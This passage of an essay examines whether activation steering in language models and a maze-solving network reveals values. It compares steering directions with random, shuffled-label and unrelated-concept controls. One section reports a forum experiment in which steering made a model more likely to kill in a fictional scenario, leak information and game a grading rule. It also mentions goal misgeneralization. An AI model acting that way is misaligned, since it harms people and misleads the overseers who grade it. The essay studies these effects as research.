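The objection also has limited force because much of the published evidence about motive-like targets concerns only what models write. Bas and Novak call misaligned behaviours "primitive" drives, but they measured deception and power-seeking by having a judge model score the answers. No steered model had to give anything up to gain power. A model steered to write about bridges is a fair comparison for claims of this kind.

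Comparing steering towards values with steering towards arbitrary concepts also requires scoring both equally strictly. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) steered Gemma 3 1B towards "evil" and used a larger Gemma model as the judge. At low strengths, the measured rise in "evil" came from answers with words such as "cold" or "sad", which the judge wrongly counted as examples of the concept. This mistake is less likely with the Golden Gate Bridge, which is a specific object. A vague target can therefore seem easier to steer towards than a precise one only because the judge counts more answers as examples of it.

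### Strengths that no text would produce

Anthropic's researchers clamped the bridge feature at ten times its highest observed activity. Ordinary text never activates the feature that strongly, and units later in the network may respond in ways they otherwise never do. Perhaps the clamp made the model strongly favour the bridge while it was on, rather than only bringing the bridge to mind. The control would then fail, because it requires a case where steering works without involving a value.

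If strong steering can create a motive involving bridges, it can also create one involving kindness. A model that acts kindly under strong steering may then have a motive that it didn't have before. The result would show that a researcher can make the model kind, which is useful to know, but not that the model already valued kindness. The objection therefore makes the control less informative and also weakens the original claim.

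The sensible response is to steer less. If the kindness direction changed the model's decisions at strengths that occur on ordinary text, and control directions needed ten times as much, that would be a real difference between them. But using the same strength for both directions isn't a fair test if the kindness direction comes from 100 examples and the bridge direction from 10. Bas and Novak found that directions computed from few examples worked best at low strengths, while those computed from many could go higher before the text became incoherent. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) instead matches directions by their side effects. It adjusts each direction's strength until all of them change the model's next-word probabilities on neutral prompts by about the same amount, then compares their effects on the behaviour being studied.

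Researchers can also suppress a feature instead of amplifying it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that an intervention which changes behaviour shows only that some part of the network is enough to change it. The behaviour might normally come from somewhere else. If an honesty feature is part of why a model refuses to flatter people, holding it at zero should lead to more flattery, without pushing anything beyond its usual range. This test also needs a control, because holding the bridge feature at zero would presumably make the model worse at writing about the bridge, and we wouldn't call that the loss of a value.

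### Easy and hard concepts

Suppose steering works better for honesty than for bridges. A defender of the claim that steering reveals values could cite the difference as the evidence of a value component that the control argument requires.

Ordinary concepts differ in how strongly they respond to steering, for reasons that have nothing to do with values. Billa found that much depends on how well a direction lines up with the model's output words. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) found large differences with another method. Some models contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. The experiment changed the router's selections to favour the experts associated with a concept, then measured how much more likely the concept's words became. Religion gave the strongest effect of the nine concepts, but few people would conclude from this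 that the model is religious. Nor did religious words simply have more room to rise, since they started out more probable than the words for most of the other concepts.

One bridge is therefore a poor control. A researcher needs many ordinary concepts to see where honesty falls among them. If 10 out of 50 do at least as well as honesty, then about 20 per cent of directions without a value component reach that level. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that the honesty direction has a value component. Honesty's result could raise that to at most 56 per cent, and only if a value component would guarantee such a result. That is fairly good evidence, and much better than a comparison with one well-chosen bridge could provide. She would also want the 50 concepts to resemble honesty in the things known to affect steering, such as how well the direction lines up with the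 output words, because differences in those might explain the gap.

It isn't obvious which measurements to match on. Across 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found essentially no correlation (−0.045) between how far apart the examples behind a direction were and how well it steered, although they had expected greater separation to improve steering.

Unequal steering also limits what a failure can show. A model might have a value encoded in a form that adding a direction can't change, so steering for it would do nothing. The earlier calculation, in which a failure halved the probability, assumed that value components nearly always make steering work. If they often don't, a failure should lower the probability by much less.

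### Features that describe and motivate

So far the argument has treated a feature as either a description or a motive, but some representations are both. In an example from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, a hen's food call indicates where the food is and also brings her chicks to it. Millikan called such signals "pushmi-pullyu" representations, after the two-headed animal in Doctor Dolittle. A network's honesty feature might work the same way, if training connected it so directly to the choice of honest answers that no separate component did the valuing.

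The control argument is compatible with a feature both describing and motivating. It requires only that description is often enough for steering to succeed, so a feature that also motivates will look much the same in a steering experiment as one that doesn't. If the honesty feature also motivates, the evidence has to come from an effect that a purely descriptive feature wouldn't have.

This possibility makes the controls a little less reliable, since some ordinary concepts could have a second role too. For example, a model trained to be a tour guide might have learned to favour famous bridges. Researchers can deal with this by using many control concepts and avoiding any that the model's training might have rewarded.

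### What doesn't follow

The argument doesn't support the further conclusion that the kindness direction steers without a value component, as bridge directions do. In the worked example, success raised the researcher's probability of a value component from 20 to 22 per cent. If she had started at 70 per cent, perhaps because the model goes out of its way to be kind when nobody is steering it, a success would leave her at 72.

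If we can also steer a model with arbitrary concepts, such as bridges, then a steering result no longer gives us much reason to think that the model holds a particular value, but we haven't learned that the model lacks it. This is roughly like seeing a wall that looks red and then learning that a red lamp is shining on it. We no longer have much reason to think that the wall is red, since a white one would look the same, but we haven't learned that it's white.

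Brain stimulation in mice is a closer parallel. Stimulating one part of the brain makes a mouse's leg twitch, and stimulating certain neurons in the hypothalamus makes a well-fed mouse eat. The twitch shows that stimulation can produce behaviour without a motive, but it doesn't follow that the eating has nothing to do with hunger. The stimulated mice will also work to get food, which is stronger evidence of hunger than the eating alone.

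Joshi and colleagues make a similar distinction for steering in general. They consider a successful steering vector a "control handle" and require more evidence to show that the model itself computes with the concept. The direction should keep its effect on new kinds of input, leave unrelated behaviour unchanged, and combine with the model's other computations as the concept should. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. They attribute this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to its experiments. However, a model could meet all of their conditions for a concept like "bridge", so a claim about values would need further evidence.

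In *SteerCheck*, Luo and colleagues tested whether a direction against sycophancy affected Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, more than comparison directions did. The direction failed their complete test, which required it to beat three families of comparison directions both on average and on the items where it worked worst. They say this leaves the claim unestablished but isn't evidence that the effect is absent, partly because they don't know how often their test would miss a real effect. A direction for continuing English text in French passed the complete test in both Qwen3-14B and a DeepSeek model, so if we treated a pass as the mark of a value, we would have to conclude that both models want to write in French. The comparison isn't quite even, since the French test used 512 items and the sycophancy test 128, and the passes depended on fairly exact statistical assumptions.

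## Comparing a steering direction with unrelated and random ones

Researchers have compared steering directions with random directions, directions computed from the right texts but with the wrong labels, and directions for real concepts unrelated to the behaviour. Each kind of control rules out a different explanation of why steering worked.

### What each comparison rules out

To make a random direction, a researcher draws each number at random, then scales the list to have the same norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) as the direction she is studying. In GPT-2-XL, which has 1,600 numbers per activation, a random direction typically overlaps with any other direction by about 1/√1600, or 2.5 per cent, where 100 per cent means the two are identical, so it represents hardly anything in particular. If it changes behaviour as much as the kindness direction does, the kindness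 direction's effect probably comes from disturbing the network and has little to do with kindness.

To get a shuffled-label direction, the researcher keeps her kind and unkind examples, reassigns the labels at random, and computes a direction as before. This tests whether her method would have produced a working direction from these texts regardless of the labels. A shuffled-label direction resembles the random tags that Hewitt and Liang used with probes more closely than a random direction does. It also tends to lie along dimensions in which the model's activations vary, so later layers may respond to it more than to a random direction.

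Shuffling can leave some of the original concept behind. Suppose a shuffle of 60 kind and 60 unkind examples puts 33 of the kind ones in one group and 27 in the other. Subtracting the averages leaves a tenth of the original kindness difference, and scaling the result up to full size enlarges that remainder. Researchers therefore need several shuffles.

A direction for an unrelated concept, such as philosophy, represents something the model has learned to process. If it works as well as the kindness direction, pushing the model towards any coherent subject may be enough to produce the effect.

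### Refusal and philosophy in Phi-3 Mini

The clearest use of a topic as a control comes from *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024), a study of Phi-3 Mini, a small open model from Microsoft. The researchers wanted to make the model refuse dangerous requests more reliably. They asked it for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and recorded which features were active while it refused. Fewer than 100 were active on at least two tokens. The researchers clamped candidates from this list at 12 and counted refusals on 250 prompts. Feature 22373 increased refusals most strongly and consistently, so they tested it further at two strengths.

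| Measure | No steering | Clamped at 10 | Clamped at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused (WildGuard) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless prompts refused (WildGuard) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| Questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

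Refusals of harmful prompts rose as intended, but accuracy fell sharply on tests unrelated to safety. MMLU questions have four options, so the 36 per cent accuracy at the higher strength isn't far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

Some of the results already counted against one possible explanation based on the model's motives, namely that the clamp made it more guarded in general, so that it held back on ordinary questions too. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, accuracy fell even in mathematics, and on MMLU the steered model chose option C much more often than any other. A written instruction to consider safety also raised refusals of harmful prompts, to 69.5 per cent, while MMLU accuracy stayed at 68.0 per cent. Refusals can therefore rise without accuracy falling, although this increase was much smaller than the clamp's.

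The researchers then clamped feature 216, which they had found in the same refusal to explain Molotov cocktails and labelled "philosophy" after examining it by hand. With this feature clamped, Phi-3 Mini discussed Western philosophy in reply to unrelated prompts. Its accuracy fell again, in some cases by more than with the refusal feature. One steered answer wrongly credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

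Steering a model towards philosophy gives it no reason to hold back on arithmetic, so a feature can cause this kind of damage without being connected to refusal. The two features could still have damaged the model in different ways, but we no longer need a motive to explain the lost accuracy. O'Brien and colleagues attribute it to the limits of feature steering in general, though they say they don't know the mechanism. They saw a similar trade-off when they steered Llama 3.1 8B towards refusal, which lowered its MMLU accuracy from 68.0 to 59.1 per cent.

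The philosophy comparison measured accuracy, so it doesn't explain the refusals. The evidence about refusals comes from the earlier search, in which clamping five features from the Molotov response increased refusals and clamping others did not. Whether Phi-3 Mini refuses must therefore depend on which active feature is clamped, not only on how strongly.

The increase in refusals could depend on a value component that opposes harm. But the features came from the text of a refusal, so they might also represent danger as a subject, or the wording of a polite refusal. The increase in refusals of harmless prompts fits the latter readings somewhat better. Without steering, Phi-3 Mini refused harmful WildGuard prompts 52 percentage points more often than harmless ones. With the clamp at 12, the gap was 28 points. The gap narrowed partly because refusals of harmful prompts had little room left to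 rise, and an anxious person might also turn down more innocent requests. Still, if the clamp had mainly strengthened a concern about harm, we would expect fewer refusals of harmless prompts. O'Brien and colleagues say that a feature "mediates" a behaviour if changing the feature reliably changes the behaviour, and they don't claim to have found a motive.

### Effects outside the label

Controls show whether other directions have the same effect as the one under study. Researchers can also check whether that direction has effects beyond the one it is named for. *SteeringSafety* (2025) calls it "entanglement" when an edit aimed at one safety behaviour changes others.

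After Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested more systematically whether features could reduce social bias. The researchers turned 29 features related to social bias up and down, according to a short summary, *Evaluation Feature Steering in LLMs*. Some features changed outcomes that their labels didn't cover. A feature for neutrality reduced bias on nine social dimensions without making the text worse. Someone who had measured only one of the nine might have concluded that the feature encoded a concern about that particular bias.

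A feature's label may not even tell us which way steering with it will shift the model's output. The study's appendix, Durmus and colleagues' *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (2024), gives sample outputs for a feature labelled "gender bias awareness". Given the prompt "I asked the nurse a question, and", the unsteered model offered endings with both "she" and "he". Strengthening awareness of gender bias might make the model avoid stereotypes, or it might evoke them and make them more frequent in the output. O'Brien and colleagues cite the Anthropic study as evidence that a good description of when a feature is active can fail to predict what steering with it does.

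An overall score can hide these side effects. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares steering against social bias in pretrained models and in models that were then fine-tuned (trained further). Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype.

Goyal and Daumé distinguish three requirements for a specific edit. It should preserve fluency and unrelated abilities, preserve closely related behaviours, and continue to do both when the inputs change. O'Brien's refusal feature did badly on the first two, since it reduced accuracy in mathematics and made the model refuse harmless requests.

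A direction with many side effects can still act through a value component, since a strong motive can affect much of what someone does. But each side effect adds another possible explanation for the behaviour we are studying.

### Random directions that change behaviour

Random noise can affect a model's output before it is strong enough to ruin the text, as Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*. They trained a probe to predict whether the next event in a story would be "social", meaning that it would change relations between characters or the social structure around them, and used the probe's weights as a steering direction. They had OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct write 100 long stories under each condition, and another language model labelled the events.

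The table shows the percentage-point change in the average share of social events, compared with no steering. Steering strengths are multiples of the normal variation along the direction.

| Strength | Towards social events | Away from them | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | +17.1 | −24.4 | −6.6 |
| 32 | +26.1 | −32.7 | −7.8 |

The random direction, which was the same size as the social direction and at right angles to it, had about a quarter of the effect of steering away from social events. Comparing the steered stories only with unsteered ones therefore exaggerates how much the direction's content contributed to the fall. It also understates how much the content contributed to the rise when steering toward social events, because the disturbance from steering may have tended to make the stories less social. Measured against the random direction at strength 32, the changes were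 +33.9 points when steering toward social events and −24.9 points when steering away.

A pilot with Gemma-4-31B-it shows why it helps to steer both ways. At strength 8, steering Gemma away from social events reduced their share by 13.9 points, which would have looked like a success on its own, but steering towards them also reduced it, by 11.7 points. The labelling model judged that 29 of the 30 stories steered away from social events and 22 of the 30 steered towards them had degenerated. A story that no longer contains any events counts as having no social ones, so damage alone can lower the share.

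Jung and colleagues used one random direction and warn that this is a limited control. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) used many more and shows how widely the effects of random directions can vary. It looked at messages in which people share something they have made, such as a birdhouse, and want either recognition or criticism. When the sender wanted recognition, Qwen2.5-3B still offered feedback about a third of the time. Steering along a direction for what the sender wants raised the share of replies without unwanted feedback from 65 to 98 per cent.

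Kwon tested the direction on 24 messages by counting how many more replies offered feedback when he steered towards "evaluate" than towards "recognize". He repeated this with 48 random directions of equal size and 12 directions from shuffled labels.

| Model | Direction under study | Largest effect of 48 random directions | Highest score of 12 shuffled-label directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14 | 13 | 10 |
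| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 15 | 9 |

The real direction beat every control, but it beat the best random ones by only one reply. Random directions have no intended sign, so Kwon counted their effects whether positive or negative. If he had drawn a single random direction, he might have got an effect near zero or an effect of 13. The number of controls also limits how strong the statistical evidence can be. With N controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(N + 1), which is about 0.02 for 48 controls and 0.08 for 12. At least 19 controls are needed to reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

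Kwon also reports less favourable results. In an earlier run, one shuffled direction tied with the real one on the 7B model. The 14 in the table comes from short replies. When he let the 3B model write up to 100 tokens, the real direction's score fell to 4, and one random direction scored 12.

Kwon also tested a different intention, whether someone describing a difficulty wants support or help solving it. Steering towards "support" reduced unwanted solutions, but the direction scored only 6 on Qwen2.5-3B and 11 on Phi-3.5-mini, while the largest effects of random directions were 19 and 16. Kwon records this as a null result, though it would have looked like another success without the random directions.

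### When structured directions beat the target

A direction can steer a model more effectively than random noise but no more effectively than a direction for something else. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave models ten worked examples of a task, such as English words with their Spanish translations, followed by a new word. They then shuffled the answers among the examples, which hid the task, and tried to restore the correct answer by steering.

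Their direction was a "function vector". They computed it by finding the attention heads (parts of a layer that move information between tokens) whose outputs did most to restore the answer, then averaging those outputs over 45 correct prompts. They measured how much steering favoured the right answer over an alternative. A score of 0 means no gain, and 1 means the same gain as copying the activations from the correct prompt into the edited layer and every later one.

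They compared the function vector with four directions of equal size. One was random, and another was the function vector for a different task. The other two came from the target task: the difference between the activations for the correct and shuffled prompts, and an average of such differences over other prompts.

In Llama, on translation into Spanish, the function vector scored 0.824, and the comparison directions scored between −0.316 and 0.085. In Qwen, on changing verbs from the present to the past tense, the function vector scored 0.544, which was higher than the random direction (0.175) but lower than the other three comparison directions (0.612 to 0.665). Two of those three came from the same task, so their success isn't very surprising. But the third was the function vector for a different task, and it also produced the past tense better than the past-tense vector did. A researcher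 who had used only the random control would have concluded that the past-tense vector succeeded because of what it represents.

Even the Llama result doesn't show that the model uses the direction in its own calculations. The function vector was 26 times as large as the typical difference between Llama's activations for the correct and shuffled prompts, and 77 times as large in Qwen. When Shih and colleagues scaled the vectors down to the size of those differences, the scores fell to 0.017 in Llama and 0.007 in Qwen. Copying in the model's own activation from the correct prompt at that one layer also had almost no effect.

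The researchers also kept the task the same but changed which labels stood for the answers. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the steering effect did not reverse with them, and part of it stayed tied to the old words. These results come from one task and one layer in each model, which the researchers chose because steering worked well there. The results don't show how often function vectors are specific, but they do show that specificity can differ between models.

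### Taking a direction apart

An unrelated concept is only a loose control, and a closer one can help, as an informal experiment on a forum shows. Researchers steered Qwen3.6-27B along the difference between prompts that said a script would check the answer and prompts that said a human would evaluate it. Steering towards the script made the model more likely to kill someone in a fictional scenario and less agreeable when answering ordinary questions.

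A reader pointed out that the prompts differed both in who would grade the answer and in the grading criterion, since the script checked for correctness and the human judged overall quality. The reader computed a direction for each difference, removed what the two had in common, and compared them with the original direction and with random noise of the same size. The table shows results for steering at strengths −0.3 and +0.3. The last column measures how far the model followed a stated grading rule at the expense of quality.

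| Direction | Killed | Leaked information | Gaming the grading rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.14 / 0.84 | 0.34 / 0.92 | 5 / 32 |
| Script or human only | 0.32 / 0.74 | 0.82 / 0.90 | 8 / 30 |
| Correctness or quality only | 0.22 / 0.92 | 0.38 / 0.92 | 11 / 16 |
| Random noise | 0.54 / 0.36 | 0.94 / 0.48 | 17 / 14 |

Reversing the random direction changed the rate of leaking by 46 percentage points, not far short of the 58 points for the original direction, so the leaking result is weak evidence that grading matters. The results for killing and gaming the rule are stronger evidence, since the random direction changed them much less, but they seem to depend on different parts of the original direction. The rate of killing depended more on what the grader wanted, while the rate of gaming depended mostly on who the grader was. "Automated grading" was therefore a misleading name for what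 the direction did, even where its effect was clearly larger than the random direction's.

The exact numbers may not hold up, because the reader described the work as rushed, an AI model wrote the code, and the test used only one random direction. Other readers asked for baselines from unrelated contrasts, such as "anxious" and "relaxed" or "top shelf" and "bottom shelf", and the original researchers agreed that they should have included them. If a direction for shelves made the model just as violent, we would have to reject the idea that grading explains the violence.

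### What a claim about motives needs

If a steering direction beats random noise, what it represents matters, but it could represent something like a bridge rather than a value. The direction for social events beat noise in OLMo whether Jung and colleagues added or subtracted it, and nobody takes this as evidence that OLMo values friendship among its characters. We should expect most directions for subjects that a model can write about to pass the same test, so passing it is weak evidence of a value component.

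Shuffled labels have the same limitation, because a direction can beat them just by encoding the difference between the two sets of examples. Kwon's main direction beat both kinds of control on short replies, and steering with it stopped the models criticising people who wanted recognition. But when he steered the same way on messages that asked for blunt criticism, the share of replies that gave it fell from 77 to 7 per cent on one Qwen model and from 80 to 12 per cent on the other. The fall was smaller on Llama-3.1-8B, from 68 to 42 per cent. A model that cared more about giving people what they want would still have criticised on request. The direction seems to have worked like information about the sender's wishes, which was false for these messages.

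To support a claim about a model's motives, a researcher therefore needs to compare the steering direction with directions for unrelated concepts as well as random ones, and measure how each affects the outcome she wants to explain. She should also test them at a range of strengths, because Hewitt built a single direction that has four different effects at four strengths.

Even this doesn't separate a motive from its subject. That requires the tighter control, which brings up the subject without favouring it. For refusal, the control could be a direction derived from texts that describe people turning down requests. None of these studies included that comparison for a value.

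Shih and colleagues also provide an example of stronger evidence, though it does not concern values. They trained models to solve a puzzle by writing down the state after each move, then changed the model's internal representation of one state without changing the written text. In two versions of the puzzle, the model applied the next move to the altered state in 80 and 91 per cent of cases, compared with about 2 per cent for random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the answer usually changed to match. A function vector also produced the intended answer in 64 per cent of cases on the first version, although most of it lay outside the part of the activation that stored the state. The success rates alone would hardly have distinguished the two edits. The researchers could say that the model was computing with the altered state because its answers depended on both that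 state and the next move.

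## Steering a maze-solving network toward and away from cheese

Mini and colleagues studied a maze-solving network that was rewarded during training only for reaching cheese. No language model was given a comparable reward for the Golden Gate Bridge, so a motivational reading has more initial support here than it did for bridges or philosophy.

### A network trained to find cheese

Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network for an earlier study of how networks can pursue unintended goals outside training. The network controls a mouse in a maze. At each step it receives an image of the whole maze and either moves the mouse one square or leaves it where it is. It has no memory, so it chooses each move from the current image alone. The researchers trained it on 100,000 randomly generated mazes, always with the cheese somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right.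 When the mouse reached the cheese, the network got a reward of 10 and the episode ended.

After training, researchers can put the cheese anywhere in the maze. The mouse then sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner. Mini's group looked at about 5,000 mazes with a "decision square", where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. The group predicted its choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy from three distances. One was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, which helped predict the choice even after allowing for the number of steps. This distance would not matter if the mouse only weighed reward against the number of steps. The team had expected the effect from shard theory, which holds that situations activate goals.

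The network shows one sign of a value component even without steering. It finds its way to cheese in new mazes, including when the cheese is somewhere it never appeared during training. It does this inconsistently, but we have much better reason to think this network is drawn to cheese than to think Claude is drawn to bridges. We don't know whether the edits act on that attraction or on an input to it.

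### Subtracting the cheese vector

About halfway through the network, the activation consists of 128 grids, called channels, each with 16 rows and 16 columns. That makes 32,768 numbers. To get the cheese vector for a maze, the researchers put the mouse on its starting square at the bottom left and ran the network twice, once with the cheese in the maze and once without:

v = h_cheese − h_none

They then subtracted v at every step the mouse took. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 81 to 3 per cent, and the mouse mostly headed for the corner instead. Adding random numbers of similar size made its moves somewhat incoherent, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the result.

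On the starting square, arithmetic guarantees the effect:

h_cheese − (h_cheese − h_none) = h_none

The later layers receive exactly what they would receive if there were no cheese, so the mouse has to act as if there were none. On other squares the activations also depend on where the mouse is, so the terms no longer cancel exactly. The subtraction usually works there too, which is informative because exact cancellation can't explain it.

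### Redirecting the mouse with one number

The researchers looked through the 128 channels and found 11 whose high values follow the cheese when it moves. In channel 55, the value at the cheese is normally about 0.6. They set the value at another place in the grid to 5.5, about nine times as high. This is close to the ten times that Anthropic used for the bridge feature. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

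To measure this, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and aimed the edit at each square in turn. They took the probabilities p₁ to pₙ of the n correct moves along the shortest path to that square and computed their geometric mean:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

In 13 by 13 mazes, P averaged 0.647 with channel 55 alone edited and 0.695 with all 11 channels edited. These are averages per step, not the share of runs in which the mouse reached the target square. If every step of a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would follow the path without a wrong move or a pause only 1.3 per cent of the time, though it might still reach the square after wandering. Squares far from the route to the top right were harder to target. Real cheese placed on a square attracted the mouse more strongly than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

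The closest figure to an arrival rate is a guess that a member of the team made when asked in the comments on the group's post. They estimated that, in the largest mazes, local edits would succeed about 50 per cent of the time for the top-left corner and 14 per cent for the bottom-right, but said that nobody had calculated the actual rates.

In a gentler test, the researchers replaced the values in the 11 channels with those the network had computed for a different maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the mouse's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11 per cent. The channels therefore affect the mouse mainly by carrying the cheese's location, but they also carry something else.

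### Percept, target or pull

These results can be read in at least three ways. The percept reading is that the edits change what the network detects, as if cheese had vanished from one place or appeared in another. The target reading is that they change the place the network is heading for, which the sight of cheese normally determines. The pull reading is that they change how strongly the network is drawn to cheese, and it is the only one of the three in which the edits change what the network values.

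The readings predict different things when the cheese stays put, moves or disappears.

| Edit and maze | Percept | Target | Pull | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract v, cheese in its original place | Acts as if there were no cheese | Acts as if there were no cheese | Less drawn to the cheese | Often acted as if there were no cheese |
| Subtract v, cheese well away from that place | No change | No change | Less drawn to the cheese | Usually no change |
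| Add v, cheese in its original place | Little change | Little change | More drawn to the cheese | Little change |
| Add v, no cheese | Heads for the empty place | Heads for the empty place | No change | Not reported |
| Raise one value in channel 55, no cheese | Heads for the marked place | Heads for the marked place | No change | Headed there more often |
| Raise one value in channel 55, cheese elsewhere | Acts as if there were two cheeses | Abandons the real cheese | More drawn to the real cheese | Often went to the marked place, but the cheese kept some attraction |

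The evidence counts against reading the vector as a pull toward cheese. The team first hypothesized that it carried a general motivation for cheese, but gave this up when adding the vector did almost nothing. The unsteered mouse passed the cheese by in more than a quarter of the mazes with a decision square, so a stronger pull could have made it go there more often. The vector from one maze also usually failed in another unless the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. When the positions matched, it worked even though the walls were different. If the vector weakened the mouse's interest in cheese, it should have done so wherever the cheese was. These transfer results come from looking at individual mazes, without a success rate, but they are consistent with one another.

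It is harder to tell whether the edit changed the network's percept or its target. In one variation, the researchers replaced every value in channel 55, setting the marked place high and everything else slightly negative. The mouse behaved almost as it did when they raised the one value, except that the real cheese attracted it slightly less. The real cheese must therefore still have attracted the mouse somewhat under the single edit, which suggests two apparent cheeses more than a single replaced target. The mouse also sometimes ignored the marked place, just as it sometimes ignores cheese. If the edit had directly set the mouse's final destination, we would expect the mouse to go there more reliably. I find the percept reading somewhat more likely, but a network this small may not represent "cheese is here" and "go here" separately.

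A defender of the pull reading could propose that the network has a separate attraction for each place, and that the vector turns off one of them. This proposal fits every result in the table because it makes the same predictions as the percept reading, so these experiments give us no reason to prefer it.

It is also hard to infer preferences from the unsteered mouse's behavior. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a follow-up from July 2023, examined channel 121, whose total activation is related to whether the cheese lies upwards. When the total is above 30, the cheese almost certainly lies upwards in mazes like those in training, but not in other mazes. A mouse that walks past a turning to the cheese may therefore prefer the corner, or it may have poor information about where the cheese is.

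Two other edits seem more like changes in how strongly the mouse is drawn to a place. Mini's group made a "top-right vector" by taking the network's activations for a maze with a path opened to a higher square at the top right, then subtracting its activations for the original maze. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, and the researchers suggest that it raises the priority of going there. When they also subtracted the cheese vector, the mouse ignored the cheese and went further into the corner. But the two mazes differ in where a path leads, so the vector could just represent that the way up is open. Subtracting the top-right vector didn't make the mouse less likely to go to the corner, which would be surprising if the vector controlled the priority of going there.

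The other edit comes from *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, which extends the maze work to an agent that collects several kinds of object. Adding the same number everywhere in a channel completely redirected the agent. This is harder to explain as an imaginary object, because a uniform addition can't mark a location. But in that network, strongly negative values mark regions of interest and become much more positive as the agent collects objects. Raising the whole channel might therefore make the network act as if some objects had already been collected, so that the agent goes after others without any change in its goals.

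### How the researchers read their own result

In the main text, Mini and colleagues use the language of motives, describing the vectors as "goal-modifying" and the edited activations as an "internal motivational API", meaning an interface through which a researcher can operate the network's motives. In an appendix they come closer to the percept reading, writing in its heading that subtracting the cheese vector "probably removes the ability to see cheese at a location". In two of the mazes shown there, subtracting the vector had the same effect as removing the cheese. In a third it didn't, and they call the idea that subtraction hides the cheese from the network an important but incomplete approximation.

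Readers of the group's post challenged its talk of motivations. One asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation for cheese when it could just encode the network's belief about where the cheese is. A member of the team replied that changing where the mouse thinks the cheese is would be part of redirecting its motivation. In this usage, "motivation" means whatever part of the computation attracts the mouse to a location that depends on where the cheese is. The team member also argued, in line with shard theory, that motivations have to be built from parts that aren't motivations.

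The reader agreed about the parts but thought editing beliefs wouldn't give reliable control over a more capable agent, which could make complicated plans from any belief. The reader would reserve the word "values" for parts that did allow such control. The team member accepted the point about control and said the aim was to understand how learned motivations are built.

I think both sides are right about channel 55 and disagree mainly about what "motivation" means. The edit did redirect a motivation under the team's broad definition, but that doesn't mean it changed how much the network favours cheese.

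Another reason the team gave for its view is that several channels encode the cheese's location, and each seems to start a computation that favours going to the cheese under slightly different conditions. Channel 42, for example, affects the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. This is better evidence for several partial goals than the redirection is, because it concerns how the later layers use the information. But the team said at the time that it didn't yet deeply understand how the rest of the network used any of these channels.

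Another reader was confident that the mouse just stops seeing the cheese, and suggested investigating by subtracting the cheese at different layers. Subtracting it from the input image would trivially remove it, and the same method should work at later layers as long as the network is still decoding the image. The layer where it stops working would show where planning begins. The paper's results for the cheese vector come from one layer, so they can't show where that happens.

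### Steering a plan in Sokoban

An edit can also redirect a reward-trained network without changing its perception or its values. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and it helps to plan ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used probes to look for a plan in the activations of a network that plays on an eight-by-eight grid with four boxes. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), which works out much of how such a network represents its future moves, describes the plan found with probes as causal, meaning that changing the represented plan can change the network's moves.

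Suppose the network plans to push a box left and then up, and an edit makes it represent up and then left instead. The box takes a different route to the same square. This gives no reason to think that the network now values different squares, and the researchers call what they found a plan. But someone who saw only the first push might still think the network had come to like going up.

This possibility is easy to overlook in the maze because the mouse's destination is also what it was trained to reach, so an edit that sends it somewhere else looks like it gives the mouse a new goal. The difference between a goal and a route to it is easier to see in the Sokoban network, because its plan can change while the boxes and their destinations stay the same.

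This also suggests a test for the Sokoban network, which is recurrent, so it carries activations from one step to the next. A researcher could edit its plan once, so that the plan leads to a dead end, and then make no further edits. If the network favours getting the boxes onto their squares, it should repair the plan when it can. The maze network has no memory, so once researchers stop editing it, its next move depends only on the image, and we would learn little from its recovery.

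### A control with walls

An arbitrary-concept control works differently in a maze. A language model can write about almost any subject it represents, but the mouse can only take one of five actions. A vector for the colour of the walls would probably do nothing, because colour has no bearing on where the cheese is. That failure wouldn't show that a vector that does change the mouse's route acts on a motive. A better control would be something that affects the route but that nobody takes to be the mouse's goal, most obviously a wall.

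The researcher would take a maze with an open path from the decision square to the cheese, block that path with a wall, and subtract the open maze's activations from the blocked maze's. She would then add this wall vector while the mouse moved through the open maze. Because these mazes have no loops, the wall cuts the cheese off completely. If the vector makes the network act as if the wall were there, the mouse should turn towards the corner at the decision square, just as it does when she subtracts the cheese vector. But the wall vector would not have changed its interest in cheese.

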